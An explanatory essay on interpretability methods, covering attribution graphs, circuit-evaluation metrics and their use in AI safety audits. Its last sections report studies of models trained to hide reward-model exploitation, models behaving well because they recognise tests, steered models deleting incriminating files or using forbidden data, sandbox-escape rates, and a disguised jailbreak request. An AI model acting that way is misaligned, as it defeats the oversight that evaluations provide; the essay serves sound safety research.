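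A broader test compared how the two models' internal states changed after the same disturbance. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Both measures worsened over the following layers, and errors in the size of the change became severe. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they reconstruct the activations more accurately. The graph is therefore least reliable for effects that span many layers, where its ability to chain effects would be most useful.

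The case studies are more encouraging. Claude answers "36+59=" using one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the size features stayed largely intact and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the model computes the two separately. They warn against reading much into the exact digit. The 8 could come from adding 9 to itself, but suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself.

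In these experiments, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, instead of just switching them off, to get a clear effect. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Results obtained this way can show that a route exists, but they are a poor measure of how much it contributes in normal operation.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, extended the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into an image in four steps. The model processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. For 30 target features, the researchers compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of ablating features in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.658 when the program could trace back from up to 500 nodes and 0.691 when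 it could trace back from up to 1,500. The larger limit doubled the size of the pruned graphs but improved the correlation only slightly.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph identifies better features than simpler methods do. When asked for "a white stop sign", FLUX tends to draw a red one. In the graph for a feature that detects red areas, features for the object feed into it and outweigh the requested colour. The researchers suppressed the red detector alone, then together with three earlier features chosen in different ways, on eight prompts with 30 images each.

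| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red detector only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With three chosen by how often they were active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph helped locate causes of the wrong colour, since adding its three features to the red detector raised the success rate by 26 points. But features chosen by correlation did nearly as well, and the difference of 5.4 points wasn't statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that using its features damaged fewer objects. Even this is uncertain, because the gap was 2.5 points instead of 7.9 when a vision-language model rated the same images.

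The choice of model to intervene on also matters. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built graphs for Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text. They ran all their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and conclude that these interventions prove the circuits causal. A successful intervention on the modified model shows that a feature is causal in that model, but the original may still reach the same answer in a different way.

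### Attention, errors and borrowed mechanisms

An attribution graph with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one, but not that heads find that token because it followed the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of the IOI circuit would have the same gap, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

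A missing edge is weak evidence of irrelevance, because an attribution graph doesn't show influence that works by changing attention patterns. For example, a smaller model related to Claude completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

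They suggest tracing attention with pairs of features. A head's score for attending from one position to another is

(W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k)

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions. Each stream is a sum of feature contributions, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features, one from each position. With 100 active features at each, that makes 10,000 terms for a single head and a single pair of positions. Anthropic researchers developed this approach later in 2025 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It helps to explain the scores, but a softmax still turns them into attention weights, so a change in one score affects all the others and simple multiplication no longer gives the exact result. Mazur and colleagues kept attention frozen in 2026 and described explaining it as a separate and harder problem.

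Error nodes make the missing computation visible, but they can account for much of a graph. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and misspellings, Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This limitation matters for safety work because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs. In FLUX, features carried 84% of the input to targets in the text stream but only 46% of the input to those in the image stream, where error nodes carried another 30%.

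Because errors are treated as constants, the graph also omits any influence A has on the answer through something the transcoder fails to capture. The error node stays the same however much A changes. A larger transcoder would reduce the error, but Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding features.

A transcoder could also reproduce an MLP layer's output through a different mechanism from the layer's own. Even a perfect match on the training data wouldn't rule this out, because the transcoder and the layer could respond differently to new inputs. Ameisen and colleagues try to limit the risk by training on varied text and matching every layer's output instead of only the final answer. They concede that this is no guarantee, so they treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing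 a model's steps.

Finally, the graphs normally include only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude has features for declining to answer, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. Ameisen and colleagues found this suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". Mazur and colleagues can trace the inputs to a feature even when it is inactive. On prompts for a dog, they found a text feature that suppresses the cat features. Reversing this text feature produced no cats in 36 images, and strongly suppressing the dog features produced one. Doing both, at lower strengths, produced cats in 36.1% of images. Contributions in the graph are additive, but the effect on the image looks more like an AND gate, which needs both inputs.

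### Which steps need a direct test

A claim about a single edge between two features needs the least extra checking, provided it is limited to the graph's prompt and to fixed attention. The calculation that produced the edge already establishes most of the claim, and confirming it adds little support for the rest of the explanation.

Supporting a claim that an early feature affects the answer requires intervening on that feature in the original model and measuring the effect on the answer. This is especially important when the path is long, when both positive and negative paths lead to the answer, or when error nodes supply much of the input along the way. Attention should be free to respond to the intervention. If freezing attention again changes the result a lot, the explanation is missing a step that depends on attention.

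To test whether the effect passes through a particular intermediate feature, an experimenter needs the second patched run described earlier. For the Dallas prompt, they could replace the Dallas features with Oakland features, let everything else recompute, and record the answer and the new values of the state features. They would then rerun the original prompt and write in only those state values. If this produces the same shift towards "Sacramento", the state features are enough to carry the effect. If the shift is smaller, the shortcut may carry the rest, or the transcoder's features may capture only part of what Claude represents about the state. Patching the whole residual stream at the positions that carry the state would help distinguish these two explanations, but it would also copy over any other differences between Dallas and Oakland.

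## How is a circuit claim tested, and can rival circuits pass?

Researchers who publish a circuit claim that its parts carry out a behaviour and that the rest of the network hardly matters. Direct tests of individual steps don't cover the second claim, so researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Many different circuits can pass this test, including some that leave out important parts.

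### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their IOI circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the components in C are intact, and let M be the full model. Let C \ K be the circuit C with the components in a set K also ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for *every* set K inside the circuit, so damage affects the circuit and the model equally.
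- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, some set K makes |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| large, so each component matters in at least one context.

An OR gate shows why faithfulness isn't enough. If inputs A and B are both on, the circuits {A} and {B} are each perfectly faithful, though they share no inputs. But {A} isn't complete, because ablating A turns off the circuit's output while B keeps the full model's output on. Only {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, because each input matters once the other is gone.

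Completeness is hard to check because even the IOI circuit has millions of subsets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "minimality" in a second sense, for the fraction of the network's edges that a circuit keeps. By that measure {A} is more minimal than {A, B}, so the smallest faithful circuit can omit a backup.

### Scores above 1

Most recent work reports faithfulness as a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

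f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network's logit difference.

Suppose some components add 5 to the logit difference, others subtract 2, and m(∅) is 0. The full network's logit difference is then 3.

| What the circuit keeps | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
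|---|---|---|
| Supporting components worth 4, all opposing ones | 2 | 0.67 |
| All supporting components, no opposing ones | 5 | 1.67 |
| Supporting components worth 3, no opposing ones | 3 | 1.00 |

The second circuit scores above 1 because it leaves out every component that opposes the answer. In the IOI task, negative name mover heads oppose the answer. The third circuit is more worrying because its perfect score comes from two omissions whose effects cancel.

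The score also depends on the fully ablated network's logit difference, m(∅). When the counterfactual prompt swaps the two names, m(∅) is roughly −3 instead of 0, so a circuit with a logit difference of 2 would score about 5/6, or 0.83, instead of 0.67.

### What the MIB scores measure

MIB scores a series of circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, which avoids choosing a single cut-off. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what works against the answer.

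A high CPR can come mostly from omitting opposing components. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, meaning its circuits averaged more than three times the full model's faithfulness of 1. Its CMD was almost perfect, at 0.04. The two scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20. Zhang and Wang explain that MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which puts opposing edges last, and by absolute score for CMD. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR on MIB came from the part of the faithfulness curve above 1.

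CMD has a different weakness because it weights all circuit sizes equally, so half of its range is circuits that keep more than 50% of the edges, which are too large to explain much. Failures among very small circuits hardly affect it. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.014. That is close to the best published scores, even though a GPT-2 small circuit with 1% of the edges, about 320, would recover nothing.

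The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited other teams to compete on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams. Nikankin and colleagues dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training data. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths instead of edges. The table gives CMD scores for these two methods and some of MIB's baselines (lower is better, and a dash means no result).

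| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

No method is best in every case, and the multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions. Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, where gradient estimates of the same effects do much better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, but also that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. The second explanation is plausible because ablated components can interact.

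Later results haven't produced a clear winner either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks. Zhang and Wang report that their multi-step second-order correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings.

A benchmark average can also mix prompts that the model handles differently. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gets 122 of the 586 public test questions wrong on ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark. A circuit that reproduced the model's right answers but not its errors could still score well overall.

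None of these scores measures whether a circuit matches the correct one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. The usual substitute is to train a transformer to contain a known circuit. The researchers tried this on 30 combinations of model and task, and only eight passed their check. On MIB's model of this kind, exact patching was worse than random scores at recovering the known edges, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.28 compared with 0.44.

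### The same circuit under different tests

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores change with the ablation method, and Shi and colleagues developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits. Makou and colleagues cite this and related work to conclude that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. They also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

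Newer measurements support this. MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuit found by edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the search also used counterfactual ablation, but 0.29 when it used mean ablation. The circuit found with mean ablation isn't necessarily worse, because the two kinds of ablation measure different things.

Test results also depend on which connections count as outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. A stricter test keeps only the edges that the search selected. Makou and colleagues tested a set of core edges both ways in five Pythia models, and accuracy was higher under the looser test by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because the looser test keeps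 connections that the circuit omits.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test what each part of a circuit does. The idea is to replace everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. The procedure is:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph. Match each node to part of the network and state what information that part carries.
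2. Choose a prompt.
3. For each part in the graph that feeds the output, draw another prompt at random on which the stated information has the same value. For each part outside the graph, draw any prompt.
4. Do the same for the inputs to each part, working back to the embeddings. The output now depends on activations from many different prompts.
5. Compare average performance with that of the original model.

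Suppose a researcher claims that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry *only* the position of the repeated name. Scrubbing would replace the heads' output with their output on a sentence that has the repeated name in the same position but uses all different names. The formula from the path patching experiments, 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok, predicts that the logit difference would fall from 3.30 to 2.31. This 30% loss would refute the claim that the heads carry only position, although position would still be the larger part of the signal.

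Scrubbing can therefore refute a claim that some component, connection or detail is irrelevant, but it can't refute a hypothesis for including too much. If a researcher claims that every component matters and carries all the information it has, there is nothing to replace and the hypothesis passes automatically. Scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to determine which prompts are interchangeable, so two explanations that group prompts in the same way get the same result even if they describe different computations. Errors can also cancel in the average, as they did in the third circuit in the earlier table.

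### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by swapping activations that should matter and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing instead replaces activations that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same.

MIB's example is the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The researcher proposes that certain features in the residual stream hold the carry, then runs an interchange intervention:

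1. Take 17 + 25 as the base input. Its ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Take 30 + 47 as the counterfactual input. Its carry is 0.
3. Run the *algorithm* on 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0. It gives 32.
4. Run the *model* on 17 + 25 with the proposed features set to their values from 30 + 47.
5. Check whether the model also answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two agree. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best baseline reached 65% in its best layer and averaged 54% across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, no baseline exceeded 44%. For multiple-choice questions, where the proposed variable was the position of the correct option, the best baseline reached 91% in Llama.

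The addition results count against the features the researchers tried, but they don't rule out that the model carries. It might store the carry elsewhere, or add numbers in another way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to when it computes the last digit separately from the approximate size of the sum. A high score isn't conclusive either, because it depends on how much freedom the researcher had in choosing the features.

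### When the map does the work

The proposed features are usually directions, which a linear map reads from the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily powerful instead of linear, it can align any neural network with any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

The reason is that the map can act as a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the table can identify the input from its activation and list the values that an algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it can write back an activation that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. In that case the table, rather than the network, implements the algorithm.

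Allowing only linear maps is a natural reply, but a linear search can still mislead, as it did on Makelov and colleagues' MLP layer with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained on simple tasks.

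Two entries in the shared task added non-linear steps during training. On a task about facts such as which continent a city is on, they averaged 83% and 84% in Llama, compared with 75% for standard distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods might find variables that the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls. The simpler of the two methods did about as well as the other, so there is little evidence that the extra flexibility was needed. I'd want to see any such method fail on a randomised network before counting its success as evidence about a trained one.

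### Many circuits, and perhaps one mechanism

Even with a fixed test, a circuit search may return very different circuits after small changes to the data or settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that this happens because a component's exact effect varies a great deal from one input to another, and circuit searches amplify this variation.

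Changing the search method has a similar effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the 200 highest-ranked edges from two attribution methods on ten tasks in two models. On average, 42% of the edges that either method selected were on both lists, which means the lists shared about 118 of their 200 edges. This is far more than chance would produce, but about 80 edges on each list were missing from the other.

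In separate work in 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that noise isn't the only problem. They trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every explanation that met current standards. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, a network could have several circuits with no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal abstraction test on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

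Makou and colleagues accept that circuits aren't unique but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. They studied how Pythia models copy sequences. Given random words in the pattern A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by how common the words were in the training data, and added a mixed control. They used ACDC to search for a circuit three times per condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

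The edges varied a lot between searches, but this hardly affected the circuits' accuracy. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches. When the researchers tested a circuit on data from another search in the same band, its accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own data, depending on the model.

They also tested edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition. In the largest model, adding these edges to a core common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in that condition and 73.3 points in the others. If the edges were specific to rare words, for example, they should have helped much less with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the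 full circuits.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained six small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The same tests found differences in both structure and function, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

This is good evidence that different lists of edges don't imply different mechanisms, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but those found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger. They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. That mainly shows that later layers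 use the result in the same way, since two different ways of finding the right word could still end in the same representation.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of the model it was made from than to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, neither similarity should be consistently greater.

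They first tried this on 600 transformers, each built to use one of six known algorithms to detect whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers and 0.01 between those four and the two that count them. On IOI, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier reports that the families use different circuits. But the method needs a circuit to start with, so a mistake about which components are irrelevant would carry over into the comparison.

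### Why not take the smallest circuit?

There are three objections to choosing the smallest faithful circuit. The OR gate showed the first two, since {A} and {B} tie for smallest and neither is complete. The third is computational. Sun and Toneva cite Adolfi and colleagues (2025) for the point that mechanistic analysis becomes computationally prohibitive on larger models.

Finding the smallest faithful circuit can be hard. Suppose the output stays on only if each of many overlapping groups of components has at least one intact member. The smallest faithful circuit is then the smallest set that includes a member of every group. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. It is much easier to prune edges until removing any other edge would make the circuit unfaithful, but the resulting circuit may be far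 from the smallest.

### Bounds that survive repeated checking

Some of the disagreement between circuits may simply come from testing too few prompts and interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error bounds for scores of this kind. The method requires the researcher to state what the score averages over:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where Y is a score between 0 and 1, X is an input drawn from a stated distribution D, and I is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution Π.

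The choice of Π can matter more than the number of tests. In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit-recognising network from 512 units to the 256 whose activations varied most. Each test swapped some of these units' values between two images and checked whether the original and reduced networks still predicted the same digit. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A fidelity figure for the reduced network is therefore incomplete without the swap probability used to measure it.

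For n tests fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one with probability 1 − δ. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is ±0.030. But the bound fails if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment, since each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore gives each sample size its own error allowance,

δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

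These allowances add up to δ over all n, so the chance that *any* of the intervals misses the true average is at most δ. The researcher can therefore stop testing at any point. This guarantee requires a wider interval, ±0.070 after 2,000 tests.

A second method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, the program starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets repeatedly that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The program rules out a value if betting against it turns the one unit into 20. In tests on IOI circuits, this narrowed the interval from ±0.070 to about ±0.005.

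Researchers often want to concentrate on interventions that have already exposed failures. The plain average would then overstate the failure rate, so Asiaee draws from a mixture

q = (1 − α)Π + α q̃

where q̃ is the researcher's current choice, and multiplies each result by Π(I)/q(I). Suppose one intervention makes up 1% of Π and always fails, and nothing else does. With α = 0.3 and q̃ always choosing that intervention, it makes up 30.7% of the tests. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, so the weighted failure rate is still 1% on average. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps the bounds usable. They remain valid as long as the researcher chooses q̃ before seeing the next result.

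Adaptive sampling, which adjusts to past failures, wasn't faster than ordinary sampling in Asiaee's small comparison. Showing that one reduced network's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with adaptive sampling. Showing that another network's fidelity was at least 0.90 took 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively. Adaptive sampling is useful because a researcher who searches for failures can still report a valid average. Someone who picks the best of several circuits needs a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of circuits.

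A precise score can reveal little about the mechanism, as the IOI results show. Asiaee restored the clean activations of selected heads in a counterfactual run and measured how much of the logit difference came back. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and the three name movers alone recovered 96.4%. The betting method certified both as above 95% after fewer than 1,000 tests. The three heads score so high because their clean activations already include the effects of earlier heads. The score also caps recovery at 100%, so it can't detect when a circuit omits opposing heads. Asiaee states that the bounds apply to the estimate, not to whether a circuit captures the right causal structure.

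A more demanding Π would ablate random parts of the circuit and compare the result with the full model under the same ablations. The bounds would then apply to average completeness over the sampled subsets, but not to completeness on the worst subset.

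## Do relevance claims hold up when safety audits rely on them?

Safety auditors use evidence about a model's internals to help decide whether to release it or how closely to monitor it. They may want to find a hidden objective, explain a harmful action, or show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

Internal evidence is most useful for finding a hidden objective, because the auditor only uses a feature or circuit to decide what to test. If a feature that seems to represent flattery is unusually active, the auditor can write prompts that invite flattery and see what the model does. A false lead wastes some time but doesn't produce a wrong conclusion. Explaining a harmful action requires stronger evidence, since the auditor has to show that the component influenced that action. Showing that a model has no hidden objective is hardest, because null results have to hold in contexts that nobody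 has tested. If the model might behave well only when it detects a test, good behaviour can't settle the question, and the internal evidence may have to support the conclusion alone.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had been trained to hide. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Sparse autoencoder features helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data and check their ideas by prompting, so the result doesn't show how well internal evidence would work alone. Because the researchers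 had planted an objective, the experiment also can't show how reassuring it is when an audit finds nothing.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

In tests described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios designed to tempt it into misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model took no such action in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. It may have behaved well only because it noticed this, and its behaviour alone couldn't show whether that was the reason.

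Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations that represent this recognition, then pushed the activations away from them while the model responded. Some directions were sparse autoencoder features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Others came from contrasting two descriptions, for example one of an AI undergoing testing and one of an AI having a conversation with a user. The results for three sets of scenarios were:

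| Scenarios | Unsteered: remarked on a test | Unsteered: misaligned | With recognition suppressed: misaligned | Claude Sonnet 4: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first set, every direction made the model remark on a test less often, but many had little or no effect on misaligned actions. As a control, Anthropic pushed equally hard along ten random features, which reduced the remarks by less and never caused a misaligned action. The strength of the push alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

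The control has two gaps, however. First, it used only ten random features. Even if none of them has an effect, up to about a quarter of all such features still could, at 95% confidence. Second, Anthropic matched the random features' strength only to that of the other autoencoder features. The directions from contrasting descriptions varied in length, so they had no control of equal strength. One of these directions produced the most striking transcript in the card. The unsteered model had refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test, but the steered model deleted them without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that the model can recognise a test without saying so, but concedes that steering may simply have made it reason less well.

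Another transcript fits poorly with that second explanation. In a longer simulated audit, the model had access to user data marked "do not use". The unsteered model left the data alone. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used the data while stating that this violated the policy. In these longer audits, the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. The extra misbehaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions, and the model didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

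The 8–9% figure is a poor estimate of how much the model's behaviour normally depends on recognising tests, because it is the highest result from several directions and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to get large effects without making the output incoherent. Anthropic also left garbled transcripts out of the analysis.

The "Fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on such scenarios as training went on, and suppressing it makes misaligned actions more common. Anthropic infers that the feature's growth probably explains part of the fall in misbehaviour during training. However, the researchers chose how strongly to suppress the feature, and that amount doesn't match the change that training made. A closer test would set the feature in the final model to the values it had in an earlier version on the same prompts, then count how many misaligned actions return.

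Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without intervening on them. It used 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model because the final version remarked on being tested so often that too few other responses remained for comparison. Among responses with no such remark, the features' activity predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance, and the prediction was weaker still when it used only the prompt. The card gives good evidence that these directions can change behaviour in tests, but much weaker evidence that they account for a large part of it. Anthropic says that it doesn't yet understand the mechanism, and that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

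### Internal evidence in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, but had limited effects on other evaluations.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of this. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case the same protection would operate on real requests. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to check which is right. One way would be to measure how active the directions are on real misuse attempts and see whether suppressing those directions makes the model more compliant.

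He also reports that steering reduced the model's spoken awareness of tests but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. This makes steering's limited effects on other evaluations hard to interpret. If the model still recognises the test, its good behaviour under steering is no evidence of how it would behave if it didn't.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, uses internal evidence to help explain harmful actions. Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. If so, the actions can't be explained by a failure to notice that they crossed a line. But a representation of wrongdoing can be active during an action without affecting it, so showing an effect would require intervening on the representation.

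Auditors can also err in choosing which representations to examine. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods for the earlier Mythos Preview, describes taking features from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and using gradient attributions to pick out the causally important ones. Gradients can miss a component whose effect has saturated, and a search in one layer misses anything that layer's autoencoder doesn't represent. These omissions matter little if the auditor treats a feature only as a lead for further investigation, but they weaken any conclusion that nothing else was involved.

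The ambiguity in the Sonnet 4.5 results has since become more pressing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) covers more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion of being in an evaluation than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

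The drop to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Suppressing that recognition in the same scenarios would help separate these explanations, provided that it also reduced unspoken awareness. Anthropic's overall assessment draws on interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, and testing by outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

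### A circuit for steered refusal

Unlike these experiments, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces how shifting a model's activations along one direction changes its response. It studies refusal in three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The steering vector is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it at every token makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

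They then looked for a circuit that carries steering's effect. The clean run used steered activations and the counterfactual run used unsteered ones, both on the same text. They scored edges with EAP-IG and tested the resulting circuits by setting every edge outside them to its unsteered value. About 10% of the edges recovered 85% of steering's effect on the logit difference. The remaining edges alone recovered almost nothing, and random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

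This is causal evidence with good controls, but the circuit explains steered refusal, which may work differently from unsteered refusal. The 85% refers to preferences between next tokens while the model reads a fixed response, so it doesn't mean the circuit preserves 85% of refusals.

A separate experiment measured whole responses while freezing all attention patterns, which determine where heads attend, at their unsteered values. This weakened the steering by only 8.83% on average, although the loss reached 15% for Llama on harmful requests. Freezing the information that heads read and copy weakened it by 64%. These results may understate how much attention patterns matter for refusal, because steering puts the same vector at every token, so heads don't have to find it. In an ordinary harmful request, the harmful part may be a few words in the middle of the prompt, and some head has to attend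 to them before the model can refuse.

### Checking written reasoning with attribution graphs

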